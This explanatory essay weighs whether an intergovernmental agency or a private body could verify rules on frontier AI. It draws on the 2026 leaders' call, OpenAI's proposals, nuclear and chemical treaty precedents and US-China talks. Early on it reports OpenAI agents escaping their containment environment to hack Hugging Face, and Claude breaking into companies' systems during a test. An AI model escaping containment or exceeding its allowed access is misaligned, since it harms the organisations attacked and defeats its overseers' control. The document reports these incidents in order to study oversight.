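# Is a new intergovernmental AI agency too ambitious, and could a private body verify AI rules instead?

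## The proposed agency and the case for it

Heads of government, AI companies and scholars have been proposing an international AI agency since 2023, but nobody has founded one yet. In most versions, the agency would write common safety standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and check whether the companies that build those models, and the countries where those companies work, follow them. The usual template is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites to confirm that governments are not diverting material into weapons.

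A handful of companies, almost all of them American or Chinese, build frontier models, and much of the outside checking of those models is voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test new models by agreement with the companies. Most other governments have no comparable team. An agency would make some of this checking an international obligation. Critics doubt that governments would consent to that, or that inspectors could do the work with present methods, and some people would prefer that a non-governmental body do the checking. How ambitious the agency looks depends a good deal on its tasks, and its supporters propose quite different ones.

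### The call of September 2026

The most prominent request for an agency came on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page statement at UN headquarters in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can use scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international body that could set standards, "enable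 verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability at which agreed duties begin, such as being able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help.

Twenty-two leaders signed the text published that day. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, the presidents of South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, probably because Finland's president and prime minister signed separately. The list stayed open to other leaders. Stanciuc also noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India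 were not on it.

The proposal came when it did because of a series of accidents. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* describes the main ones. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had broken into three companies' systems during a test, because a faulty configuration had left it connected to the internet. The signatories refer to such events without naming any company.

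The statement is not binding. As Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, it does not establish an agency, fix any thresholds or create a testing regime, and governments would have to negotiate all of that. Its wording is also cautious. Member states are to "explore" an institution that would "enable" verification, which means checking whether a party keeps to an agreed rule rather than taking its word. The institution could employ its own inspectors or accredit other people's, so the leaders' proposal leaves room for a private verifier.

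The "existing mechanisms" probably include two that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* records the decision. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments, companies and scientists meet. Neither carries out inspections. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported another option, proposed by Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, a few days after the launch. He suggested that the UN consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, as it had for climate change. In a framework convention, states first accept general duties and an institution to oversee them, and negotiate specific limits later. This makes it easier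 for states to join at the start, but leaves the most difficult limits unsettled.

### From 2023 to 2026

The comparison with the IAEA predates the incidents, and one of the companies the agency would oversee was early to make it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even a machine that matches people in every area. They thought any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would eventually have to answer to an international authority. That authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model.

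They expected companies to adopt some of the agency's likely requirements voluntarily, then individual countries to put them into law, and the agency itself to follow. They wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and to let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. They also thought projects below the threshold should face no licences or audits.

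The next month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states, not UN staff, could create one. TRT World, which carried his remarks, also reported support from Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Guterres promised a high-level advisory body in the meantime. He still favoured an agency three years later, when he welcomed the Norwegian and Finnish initiative on the day of its launch. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), he urged member states to explore the institution, in nearly the same words as the statement.

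OpenAI returned to the IAEA comparison in May 2026, a few hours before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told reporters that it would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, and that such a body could resemble the IAEA. Lehane's idea was to link the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other governments were setting up, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In June, Altman told the leaders of the G7 industrial democracies that the world needed an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

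His July newspaper article went further and suggested penalties as well as standards. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him proposing a US-led forum that would serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and make the technology available to the nations and companies that take part and follow the rules. A country that broke the rules could presumably lose access.

By September the company was asking for something milder. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* came out on the same day as the statement in which leaders in New York called for mandatory testing. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the company wanted the United States to lead work on shared measurements, common severity levels for incidents, and ways to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. It added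 that such standards would not automatically bring licensing, mandatory reviews before release, or approval requirements. The 2023 proposal was for an authority that could restrict deployment. OpenAI's earlier support for an "IAEA for AI" is therefore weak evidence that the company would accept an inspectorate now.

In November 2026 France led a voluntary declaration on information sharing, early warnings of serious incidents and a common framework for managing risk. Several governments endorsed it, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

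### Five jobs an agency might do

"Oversight" can mean at least five jobs: setting standards, monitoring, verifying, judging compliance and enforcing. To see how they differ, suppose governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations, a figure chosen only for illustration. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic. Engineers count FLOPs to measure compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI.

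**Setting standards** means choosing the limit and defining what counts towards it. A developer may abandon a training run halfway and start again, use one model to write training text for another, or adjust a finished model with further training. If each company decided for itself whether these operations count, two companies with identical projects could fall on different sides of the limit.

**Monitoring** is the routine gathering of information. Companies might report large training runs in advance, and chip makers might report their sales. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought in 2023 that tracking compute and energy use could help a lot. The total number of operations in a run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly right for recent hardware, a data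 centre with 100,000 chips reaches the limit of 10^27 operations in about 116 days. A centre with 1,000 chips would need more than 30 years. A monitor could therefore watch only the large centres, provided nobody spreads a single run over many sites.

**Verifying** means establishing whether the information is true. Suppose a company reports that it trained a model on 100,000 chips for 70 days, which comes to about 6 × 10^26 operations and is well within the limit. A verifier would look for evidence the company does not control or could not easily fake. If the chips actually trained the model for 120 days, the total is about 1.04 × 10^27, and the company has broken the rule.

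**Judging compliance** begins after the facts are established. The company may answer that for the last 50 days its chips were training a second model, or that an engineer misread the reporting form. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the explanation, whether there was a breach, and how serious it was. These questions are partly legal, and they become diplomatic if the company's home government takes its side.

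**Enforcing** means penalizing the party at fault, for example with a fine, an order to withdraw the model, or a cut in its supply of chips. A competent engineer with access to the site can measure a training run, but enforcement requires powers that technical skill can't provide, such as the power to stop a shipment at the border, which only a government has.

### How the IAEA divides the work

The IAEA system divides these jobs among separate bodies. Its central rule comes from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspection. Each of those states signs a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material. The agency's inspectors, who are international civil servants under a director general, compare the declarations with what they find on site. The director general passes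 their reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, which decides whether a state has failed to comply. If it has, the board calls on the state to remedy the failure and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The board can also impose modest penalties, such as withdrawing technical assistance or suspending a member's privileges. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that every UN member must apply, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

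In the compute example, inspectors would discover the 120 days of training, a board of governments would declare it a breach, and the Security Council or a group of willing states would cut off the supply of chips. Politics can influence the outcome at each handover. The arrangement also protects the inspectors, because they answer for the accuracy of their measurements and leave the accusation to governments. The other parts of the system are committees of states, which people who want an "IAEA for AI" often overlook because they are thinking only of the inspectors.

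### Three legal forms

A body that verifies AI rules could take one of three legal forms.

An intergovernmental organisation, such as the IAEA, is a body whose members are states. They usually create it by treaty, and international law governs it. Its powers come from its members' agreement. The members owe their duties to one another, so a government that shuts out the inspectors breaks a promise to every other member. The organisation's staff usually have legal immunity for their official work, and a court in the host country cannot order them to hand over their files.

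A private body is a non-governmental organisation, usually a non-profit, set up under one country's law rather than by treaty. A well-known example is the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit registered in the US state of Delaware. Its board writes accounting standards that more than a hundred jurisdictions have adopted. A private body can start work as soon as it has money and staff. It can enter a company's premises only if the company agrees or a government has passed a law requiring the company to admit it. It is also subject to the courts of the country where it has its seat.

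In a public-private partnership, governments share control with companies, charities or other non-state members. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers and a private foundation on its board. It is legally a Swiss foundation, so a partnership can be a private body in law and still give governments a vote.

Whether the body is intergovernmental or private does not determine what it does. An intergovernmental organisation might only publish standards, and a private one could carry out inspections if a law gives it access.

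### The supporters' case

Two articles from July 2026 make the case for an agency. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a professor at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Both served on the advisory body that Guterres had promised in 2023. The agency would maintain a global base of evidence and support common standards for testing, incident reporting and monitoring. It would also help governments train regulators and give states a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. They say it would not be a world government for AI or license every model.

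The other article is by Gabriel Accascina, who spent much of his career in the UN's development programme. He complains that everything the UN has produced on AI belongs to the demand side. The UN treats AI as a product that arrives from elsewhere, and considers how to spread its benefits and soften its effects. It has no real presence on the supply side, where companies build frontier models, test them and decide on their release. It has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work and no arrangement for evaluating a training run. Accascina would begin with a small permanent evaluation unit, built from what the UN already owns, such as its International Computing Centre.

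Set against the five jobs, the proposals differ more than their common label suggests.

| Proposal | Setting standards | Monitoring | Verifying | Judging compliance | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Assumed | Tracking of compute and energy | Inspections, audits and tests | Assumed | Limits on deployment |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Yes | Governments share incident reports | "Enable" it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
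| Chesterman and Hall, July 2026 | Supports common standards | Evidence base and information sharing | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Accascina, July 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Tests models by agreement with companies | Not listed | Not listed |

Only the oldest proposal describes an agency with powers over companies. An objection that defeats that proposal, such as that no great power would let foreigners restrict its companies' products, may not apply to the Chesterman and Hall agency. Likewise, some of the best arguments for a treaty body concern inspection, and they do little to support an agency that would not inspect.

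The most important of those arguments is the legal right of entry. The British and American institutes see frontier models because the companies let them, and a company that objects to the terms can stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI companies give independent evaluators the sort of access an employee has. That would be a large step, but the companies could still withdraw the access. Under a treaty, a state that ratified would then pass a law requiring companies on its territory to admit the agency's inspectors. A company that refused would break that law, and a state that tolerated the refusal would break its promise to the other members, who could raise the matter on the agency's board. Someone would therefore have to explain a refusal, which under a voluntary agreement is merely the company's decision. Chesterman and Hall argue more generally that voluntary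 commitments have a role but cannot replace public authority, and that companies asking for trust have been resisting scrutiny and liability. The right of entry would apply only in member states, so inspectors could not demand access to a laboratory in San Francisco unless the United States had joined.

Supporters also want the agency for the sake of countries that have no AI companies to inspect, because every country at least has a seat in a UN body. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and to comply the company took them offline for everyone. About two weeks later, Accascina writes, the Commerce Department let roughly a hundred American institutions use the most capable model again. Both decisions came from the White House. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called the restriction "strictly nationalist"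 but could do little more than plead for access. Countries such as Kenya and Moldova had even less say. Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the safety assurance that two countries get from testing. Chesterman and Hall argue that most states cannot meaningfully regulate frontier AI, so they will import standards they had no voice in writing.

The June episode supports this argument less than it seems to, because it was about access to a product, and an agency that verified safety rules would not oblige anyone to sell one. The agency could give a small state assurance, in the form of a judgement about a model's risks from somebody other than the seller or the seller's government. A seat would not bring equal influence, however. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI agency that wanted the United States and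 China to join would very likely have to offer them something similar. Even on those terms, a seat would be more than most countries have now.

The argument from expertise is more practical. People who can test a frontier model are scarce and expensive, and nearly two hundred governments cannot each hire a team of them. One shared staff could test a model once and report to all. Accascina thinks the companies would gain as well. He argues that they already submit to voluntary tests partly because the result is a credential they can show to customers and critics, and that a credential from an international body would count in more countries and spare them a separate deal with each one. This is a good reason to pool the work but a weaker reason for a treaty, because the national AI institutes already develop shared methods without one, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,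 Evaluation and Science. Lehane's suggestion in May amounted to building on the same institutes. Chesterman and Hall accept that pooling has begun, but say an agency could bring these efforts into a global institution and extend the capacity beyond wealthy states.

The existing network cannot easily offer permanence. A government can close its institute or change its mission after an election, and the June directive showed how fast a single administration can reverse itself. A treaty organisation is harder to undo, because its members fund it year after year, its staff keep their records and skills, and a state that wants to leave has to do so in public. Accascina argues that the lasting arrangements for frontier AI are taking shape now, in deals between laboratories and their host governments, in private ventures and in export controls. Once these exist, he says, later decisions will tend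 to extend them, because that is easier than building a multilateral alternative. Chesterman and Hall expect that, without an agency already in place, the first real crisis, perhaps a cyberattack or a financial shock, will force governments to improvise. They think that building guardrails before a disaster nearly always costs less than making repairs afterwards.

Accascina cites the history of the IAEA to answer the objection that an AI agency is politically impossible. In 1953 two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, held nuclear capability, and neither seemed likely to open its facilities to outsiders. Four years later the agency existed, because both had concluded that they were better off seeing each other's facilities and letting their own be seen. The precedent shows that rival powers can build such institutions, but the IAEA did little inspecting at first. It gained wide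 inspection powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and those powers applied to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their weapons programmes closed and opened only the civilian sites they chose to offer. The frontier AI models are in the leading powers' most valuable projects, so an AI agency would have to inspect those projects, which the IAEA never did.

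Both articles deal with this difficulty by starting small. Chesterman and Hall would begin with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies rather than wait for a universal treaty. The coalition would at first look more like a public-private partnership than an intergovernmental organisation. They name Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the countries that could lead it, and they insist that the United States and China, though indispensable in the long run, should not be able to delay the start. Accascina would have the laboratories extend to his UN unit the voluntary agreements they already honour with British and American testers. Either plan could start within a year or two, but neither would include a right to enter laboratories. UN evaluators would be there by invitation, as the British and American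 testers are today, and the company could ask any of them to leave.

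## Political objections: the leading powers, sovereignty and delay

An agency that tests models by invitation requires little of governments, but one that verifies rules would need the consent of the United States and China, neither of which has offered to admit international inspectors. Critics consider this objection nearly decisive. They add that states rarely give up authority over a strategic industry, and that treaties take years to write while AI changes in months.

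### The leading powers refuse

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), introduces the sentence as something the administration has said many times. Kratsios argued that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that international bodies bring bureaucracy and central control. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance keeps up an atmosphere of fear. Supporters of an agency admire nuclear inspectors, but Kratsios sees nuclear power as a source of abundance that the world abandoned for decades, and he does not want AI to go the same way.

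The administration objects to an international body with authority over American companies, but it will apparently sign general declarations and support common standards. In the same speech, Kratsios announced an initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents and said that people would not trust AI without some policy framework to protect them. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out that the United States also joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the summit's Delhi Declaration. It had not signed the statement from the previous year's summit in Paris. A private verifier working to industry standards might avoid part of the administration's objection.

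Trump and Xi also agreed in May to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired the first round in September, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of dialogue in November. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

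Neither side accepted any limit on what it may build. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He said China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead by at least a year, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Trump was objecting to letting a rival see American AI work, which any inspection would do to some degree, whoever employed the inspectors. That is a worse problem for a verifier than Kratsios's objection to international bureaucracies, which one could try to design around.

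A government using the incident channel could only give its word that it was not attacking, and a verifier could check that claim. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He thought it unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the two sides had defined an "incident", which might be a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

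Expectations for the November talks were higher. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, described a more demanding agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would first settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then agree which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. That last item is the closest either country's public discussion has come to enforcement. The account also quoted a Californian state senator, Jerry McNerney, who thought California could try cooperating with China before Washington was ready.

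Trump and Xi agreed on less in November. They met in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November, and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. The agreement became public when Bessent described it on television. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI). The governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also still have to decide which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the same summit, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next formal round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. If it took place, it seems to have led to no published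 agreement by early December. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, had told AFP beforehand that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Supporters of an agency can point out that the American position has moved. The administration rejected global governance in February, but by the autumn it was discussing incident reports and pre-release testing with its main rival, and an agency would need agreed definitions of both. However, it has moved towards talks between two governments, in which nobody checks what either says.

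They have a better answer, which is access to foreign markets. Kratsios boasted in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. If the governments behind the September call, several of them with large markets, made independent testing a condition of sale, an American company would have to submit to it or give up those customers, whatever the White House thought of global governance. The White House might retaliate with tariffs or forbid the company to cooperate, so the threat is far from certain to work. It would also cover only the models that a company wants to sell abroad. A laboratory could still train a model for its own use, or for the Pentagon, without answering to any foreign regulator.

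### States keep their authority, and their interests diverge

Even a government that has no quarrel with the UN may not want foreigners inspecting its most valuable companies. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith discussed this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early proposal for an international AI agency. They used the term "sovereignty costs" for what a state gives up when it binds itself to an international rule or institution. A state gives up least when it has to accept a particular decision it dislikes, more when it can no longer decide a whole class of questions by itself, and most when outsiders come between it and its own citizens or companies.

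A state gives up more sovereignty when a rule is more binding, more precise, and gives someone else more power to interpret and apply it. A declaration that AI should be safe is vague and barely binding, and it gives outsiders almost no power, which is why nearly a hundred governments and organisations could sign one in Delhi. A compute limit with inspectors takes away much more sovereignty, because it is a legal duty with a specific number, and a foreign official decides whether the state's own companies have complied. That official may also learn something about the country's weapons if one of those companies works for the armed forces.

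Erdélyi and Goldsmith still thought an agency was possible. They wanted it to begin with soft law, meaning non-binding recommendations and guidelines, because states accept these more readily and may tighten them later. But verification requires states to give up a lot of sovereignty, so an agency that every state is willing to join will probably have no inspectors, at least at the start.

The best evidence that great powers sometimes accept intrusive inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Under it, the United States, China and Russia all admit international inspectors to private chemical plants, and a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on the other's territory. But when Congress passed the law to carry out the convention, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security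 and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. No member has yet demanded a short-notice inspection of another. The great powers had also largely lost interest in chemical weapons by the time they agreed to the convention, whereas the American government calls AI a race and says it intends to win.

Robert Trager and colleagues argued in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than they did on nuclear power or aviation. Common aviation standards benefit nearly everyone, because every government wants the foreign aircraft that land at its airports to be safe and every airline wants to land abroad. Washington and Moscow were enemies, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them do so while keeping their own. With frontier AI, each leading power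 most wants to restrain the other. On 16 November, two days before the summit in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Still, the two powers share at least one fear. Bessent said in May that the planned talks were meant particularly to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. A bargain to do this would resemble the nuclear one, in which the leading powers cooperated to deny a dangerous technology to others. It might justify some inspection of American and Chinese laboratories, to confirm that they guard their models well against theft. But it would not lead either country to slow down or to show the other what it was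 training.

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify that a country's rules and regulator meet an international standard. Members would refuse to import products that depend on AI from countries without a certificate, and could refuse to export specialised chips to them. A government might then join for the sake of trade, even if it cared little about the risks. This would put real pressure on a middle-sized economy, but less on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips. The pressure on China is weakening. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy because China was building its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

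Rafael Grossi, the director general of the IAEA, which is often cited as the model for an AI agency, is a sceptic. In a July 2026 interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, published as *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He said the world of algorithms was so complex that hardly anyone could take in what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how one could put all of that in a single bag and pretend to be governing it. The headline, which translates as "Grossi opposed global control of artificial intelligence", is somewhat stronger than his words. He favoured a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's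 nuclear company. He spoke two months before the leaders' call and does not appear to have revised his view in public since.

Grossi knows better than most people what inspection requires, so his doubts deserve attention, but they apply mainly to an agency that tries to govern everything. The IAEA accounts for certain materials at declared sites rather than governing all of nuclear physics, and an AI agency could likewise confine itself to a few rules about the largest projects. His comparison with Rosatom is also less helpful than it looks, because Rosatom belongs to the Russian state and the IAEA deals with it with agreements signed by Russia already in place. An AI verifier that went straight to the companies would have no such agreements to rely on.

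### How long treaties take

Critics who say that treaties are too slow for AI can point to biological weapons as a strong example. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them but gives nobody the job of checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged in 1992. In January 1995 the convention's members began work on a protocol that would add verification, and by the spring of 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new organisation would visit a selection of them, and a state that suspected another of cheating could ask for an investigation. On 25 July 2001 the American delegation rejected the draft and said that no amendment could rescue it. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, the talks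 collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

The American delegation gave two main reasons, and both apply to AI. It said that visits would put the secrets of biotechnology companies and biodefence research at risk, and that they would not catch cheats, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons and a guilty laboratory could look much like an innocent one. AI companies have secrets at least as valuable, and a model that finds weaknesses in software can help a defender or an attacker. The comparison is weaker on concealment, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ, while training a frontier model takes a data centre full of chips, which is much harder to hide.

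Delay also hurt the protocol. The negotiation lasted six and a half years, and the rejection came six months after George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton, whose administration had supported the idea of a protocol, though with reservations. An AI negotiation of the same length that ended with the leaders' call of September 2026 would have begun in early 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its drafters would have been writing definitions for systems that nobody had yet built.

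Negotiators in Geneva began work on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in January 1994 and had a text by August 1996. India blocked consensus, but the other governments took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3. A single objector therefore need not stop a treaty from being adopted, but it can stop one from taking effect if its ratification is required. The test ban enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years after the UN vote it is still not in force. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999; China signed but never ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

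The treaty's monitoring network works anyway. In November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature, the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build the network in advance. About 300 stations now record shock waves in the ground and sound in the oceans and atmosphere, and some sample the air for radioactive dust and gas. The shock wave from an explosion reaches each station at a slightly different time, and analysts can use the differences to calculate where it began. The gas can confirm that the explosion was nuclear. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, which is small for a nuclear weapon. More than twenty stations recorded it, and about two weeks later a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected traces of radioactive xenon. The network also recorded North Korea's five later tests.

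The Vienna commission that monitors the nuclear test ban is the best reply to the complaint about delay. Governments that want a verifier can fund and operate one before its treaty enters into force, and the United States has been the commission's largest contributor for most of its life without ever ratifying the treaty. But the monitoring network succeeds because explosions produce evidence that can be detected across borders, so it didn't need North Korea's permission to detect tests there. The treaty also provides for inspections of suspected test sites, but these have never begun because they must wait until it enters into force. An AI commission set up the same way could start by monitoring data centres from outside, through chip sales, electricity use and satellite pictures. A private body could do much of that too, but neither could learn from outside what the chips were computing.

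The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 shows how fast rivals can agree when they leave out inspection. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had argued over a ban since 1958 but were stuck on underground tests, which seemed to require on-site inspections. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year, and Moscow would allow no more than three. In July 1963, after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, they agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests. It took effect that October, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades.

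Inspection seems to explain much of the delay in arms control, though domestic politics can hold up much smaller agreements. After the September summit, China announced that it and the United States would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. The memorandum is not a treaty, and it has only two parties and no inspectors. Two months later the two countries' armed forces were still trying to finish it, and *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement within the American administration.

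### The organisation in Shanghai

China created an intergovernmental AI organisation while others were still debating whether governments could do so. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), as well as Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (Arab48, 2026, *بقيادة صينية*). Arab48 counts ten African and twelve Asian members. The United States is not a member. The organisation is legally an independent intergovernmental body, like the IAEA, and has its headquarters in Shanghai. Guterres attended the signing, two months before he welcomed the Norwegian and Finnish call.

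The organisation's published aims are broad. According to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), it will promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and ensure that the technology develops in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. The announcement mentions no inspectors, duty to report incidents, binding standards or penalties for breaking them, so the organisation as publicly described cannot verify anything. The full agreement may include more detail on committees or technical standards, but the announcement would probably have mentioned a right to enter laboratories.

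China proposed this organisation in July 2025 and had its signatures within twelve months, so a new intergovernmental organisation need not take many years. The case also shows that a leading power will sometimes found such a body instead of refusing to join. It does not show that states will accept inspection, because the published terms do not provide for it. The founders gave up almost no authority, so their quick agreement is what the sovereignty objection would lead us to expect.

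Supporters of an inspecting agency could treat the Shanghai organisation as a first step, as the early IAEA was. But the IAEA gained its powers because both superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the leading powers have taken different approaches to AI. China now has its own organisation and less reason to join another, and the United States is unlikely to let a body based in Shanghai judge American laboratories. Smaller countries have been more willing to support more than one initiative. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister to sign the agreement in Shanghai, and in September its president signed the call in New York.

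## Practical objections: what inspectors could check, and at what cost

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed to admit AI inspectors, the inspectors would have to deal largely with software, rather than the metals, powders and gases that nuclear inspectors measure. Several critics think this alone rules out an "IAEA for AI".

### Why nuclear inspection works

A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are rare and very hard to make. The IAEA can therefore check a country's promises by tracking its material. The agency's inspectors check declarations in which each plant's operator lists all its nuclear material item by item, with the type, quantity, form and location (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

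The material a plant had at the start of a period, plus what arrived, minus what left, should equal what it has at the end. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 100, it should have 520. If inspectors find only 511, nine kilograms are missing, which is more than the eight that the IAEA assumes are enough for a bomb. The shortfall may have an innocent cause, such as material stuck to pipes or instrument error, but the operator has to explain it.

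Nuclear work also leaves traces. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, note that inspectors can uncover secret activity from tiny residues. A uranium sample's enrichment level can suggest its purpose, since most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent and weapons generally need about 90 per cent. But all these checks depend on access. The IAEA stopped all its inspections in Iran in February 2026, and it cannot account for material that its inspectors cannot reach.

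### Where AI differs

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Someone who steals the file by copying it leaves the original in place, so an inspector who takes inventory afterward will find nothing missing. Afina and Lewis concluded that methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI. They are right about any verifier, public or private, that hopes to track every copy of a model. Their argument is weaker against a verifier that checks how a company trains its models, because training still takes a building full of chips that an inspector can count.

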